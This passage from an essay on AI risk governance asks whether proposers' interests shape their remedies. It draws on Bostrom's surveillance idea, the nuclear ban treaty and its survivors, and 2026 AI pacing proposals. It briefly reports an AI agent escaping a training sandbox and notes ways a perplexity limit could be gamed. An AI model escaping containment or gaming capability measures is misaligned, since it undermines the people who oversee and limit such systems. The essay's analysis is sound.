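Cremer and Kemp suspected that researchers' values influenced which remedies they recommended, as well as which outcomes they called catastrophic. They observed that Ord's *The precipice* favored research on aligning AI over delaying it, although Ord considered AI the largest existential risk of the coming century. Delay is an obvious remedy to consider when the danger comes from building something, but anyone who counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe has a reason to overlook that option.

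Cremer and Kemp also criticized a proposal in Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which asks how civilization could survive an invention that let almost anyone destroy a city. One of Bostrom's answers was worldwide surveillance, in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and officers would step in when software flagged something suspicious. People whom the police already watch closely would have the most to fear from such a system. Cremer and Kemp warned that remedies for one catastrophe can increase the risk of others, and that governments could misuse the field's assumptions to justify exceptional powers.

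In Bostrom's defense, he was describing what might be necessary if such an invention appeared, and he discussed the danger of tyranny. Ord's position also has a practical defense, because in 2020 it seemed unlikely that anyone could stop the technology, but more people could at least start working on its safety. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made a similar argument for OpenAI in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023, writing that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime," and that even this might not work.

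This creates a difficulty for Cremer and Kemp, since anyone who wants a worldwide delay must explain how to enforce it without the kind of surveillance they oppose. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists a slide toward totalitarian control among the possible side effects of a pause. But inspecting large data centers and chip factories would burden a few companies, while a camera around every neck would burden everyone. If AI developers eventually needed only ordinary computers, inspecting a few sites would no longer be enough, and the difficulty would become much more serious.

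Opinions about delay can also change while a person's social position stays much the same. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord now thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He reasons that as systems improve, governments will be able to see the danger instead of imagining it. New evidence could confirm or refute this political judgment, and it doesn't depend on his being a philosopher at Oxford.

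### Survivors and the nuclear ban treaty

Nuclear weapons offer a better historical test, because some people have survived their use and others have survived test explosions. In 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused many deaths, though the exact number is disputed. The people of nearby Rongelap could not have corrected the designers' physics, but they did learn something about the government that ran the test. US officials moved them off the atoll two days after the explosion and returned them in 1957 with assurances that it was safe. They left again in 1985 because they no longer believed those assurances.

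Such experience influenced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from developing, testing, possessing or using nuclear weapons. In 2013 and 2014, governments held three conferences on what the weapons do to people. At the last, in Vienna, diplomats heard from Setsuko Thurlow, who was a 13-year-old schoolgirl in Hiroshima when it was bombed, and Sue Coleman-Haseldine, a Kokatha woman who grew up near British test sites in South Australia. The treaty's preamble, unlike the jargon Cohn learned from nuclear strategists, mentions the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, people harmed by testing, and the disproportionate effects on Indigenous peoples. Article 6 requires members to care for victims under their jurisdiction and take steps to clean up contaminated land.

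Survivors contributed in two ways. Some testified about burns, illnesses and official reassurances. Many thousands also took part in long medical studies, where researchers found that the same dose of radiation causes more cancer in women than in men. The preamble also mentions the greater harm to women and girls, a difference no survivor could have discovered just by reflecting on her own life.

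In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The United States, Britain and France declared the same day that they would never join. They said membership was "incompatible with the policy of nuclear deterrence," which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years.

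The nuclear-armed states had an obvious interest in making this claim about deterrence, as they would have had to give up their weapons, while most of the treaty's supporters had none to give up. But the claim could still be true. Testimony about Hiroshima can show what happens when deterrence fails, but not how often it would fail or whether disarmament would make war more likely. The nuclear-armed states don't know this either, because seven decades without a nuclear war could be due to good policy, good luck or both. The treaty's supporters also had a strong interest in eliminating the weapons, because soot from a nuclear war between other countries could starve them.

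The governments of affected countries chose different remedies. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where foreign powers had once tested nuclear weapons, both joined the treaty banning them. Japan, home to most survivors of the atomic bombings, relies on American nuclear protection and refused to take part in the negotiations. The Marshall Islands voted for the treaty but did not sign it when it opened for signature. Its government depends on the United States for defense and was concerned that the treaty places duties toward victims on the countries where they live. A country's alliances seem to have affected its choice at least as much as its people's experience did. A government's position is therefore a poor guide to what survivors think, and many Japanese survivors wanted their government to sign.

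### Limits, a ban or more computers

Proposals for AI vary in the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban advanced AI outright. The Future of Life Institute called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The African Union's continental AI strategy, which member states' ministers endorsed in 2024, also covers risks but puts much of its emphasis on computing infrastructure, data, skills and investment.

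| Proposer | Remedy | Who would bear much of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders | Shared limits that loosen as safeguards improve | Whichever companies reach the limit first, and people waiting for what the next model could do |
| Kaplan | Limits that also take account of abilities gained after pretraining | The same people, and companies that rely heavily on later training |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A worldwide ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms | AI and chip companies, researchers, and old or sick people whom AI might have cured |
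| African Union | Wider access to AI, with protection against its harms | Taxpayers and investors, and workers whose jobs AI replaces |

The table is a guide to interests, and says little about who is right.

OpenAI's plan has the fewest details. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company's leaders did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost," after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. If that account is accurate, Downes's criticism is too harsh. Accepting a competitive disadvantage is some evidence of sincerity,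 but it also gives OpenAI a reason to want rules that would make rivals pause too, whether or not its proposed measure is good.

That measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Lower scores are better. Kaplan objects that it misses what models learn in the next stage, reinforcement learning, when they practice tasks and get feedback. According to a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he supported this with figures for four OpenAI models:

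- GPT-4o and o1 scored almost the same on the first stage, but 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability.
- GPT-4.5 did better than o3 on the first stage, yet scored only 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3.

A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks that companies could make their scores look worse with almost no downside, and that the limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

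Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in which measure the industry adopts. But people with different interests had already made much the same criticisms. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) wrote in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, two days before Kaplan, that a company could build a very capable model with infinite perplexity by making it never use the letter Z. They also thought later training might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher despite a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested the measure, had listed progress outside the first stage of training as a problem. Since the proposer, a competitor and outside critics all accept the same flaw, their interests are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

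Larsen and colleagues still supported the limit as a start, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worried that while companies waited, researchers could go on discovering better algorithms without using them. A company that broke the rules, or a thief who stole the discoveries, could then advance very quickly. Anyone can assess that argument, but Kaplan's report that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents relies on evidence from inside Anthropic. His report is more believable because it reflects badly on his own company.

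Self-interest is a more natural explanation for the timing of calls to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September for slower progress, even though his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and thought it should not set the pace. A slowdown could help a leader keep its lead. That motive doesn't easily explain why Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favorably, unless all three expected rules that would mainly hold back newcomers. Karpf's argument is a good reason to let someone else write and enforce the rules, but it does not show that Amodei was wrong about the danger.

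The case for a complete ban depends much more on p. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain. At 99%, the gamble is not worth taking even for someone with 5 years left and 20 to gain, so their disagreement with Bostrom is not mainly about whose life matters. According to Bostrom, they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. People who share their estimate but have very different lives should mostly reach the same conclusion. Both Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed the Future of Life Institute's call, so support for a ban is at least not limited to one political camp.

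Governments in poorer countries have good reason to put access to AI first. A ban would stop them from catching up, and export controls already make advanced chips harder for some countries to get. Officials may also know things that people at a laboratory in San Francisco do not, such as how many rural clinics have no doctor and could use a diagnostic program. Such knowledge helps show what people would lose from a halt, but it is not evidence that superintelligence would be safe. Not every researcher in these countries puts access first, and the ILINA Program in Nairobi trains Africans to work on AI safety.

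An offer of compensation could help tell the two kinds of objection apart. Suppose rich countries proposed a halt and promised poorer ones free use of existing medical and agricultural AI. A government that then dropped its opposition had probably been worried about what it would lose from a halt. If it still refused because it expected the rich countries to continue in secret, its objection would be a claim about how those countries behave, and its officials could cite treaties they had seen those countries break.
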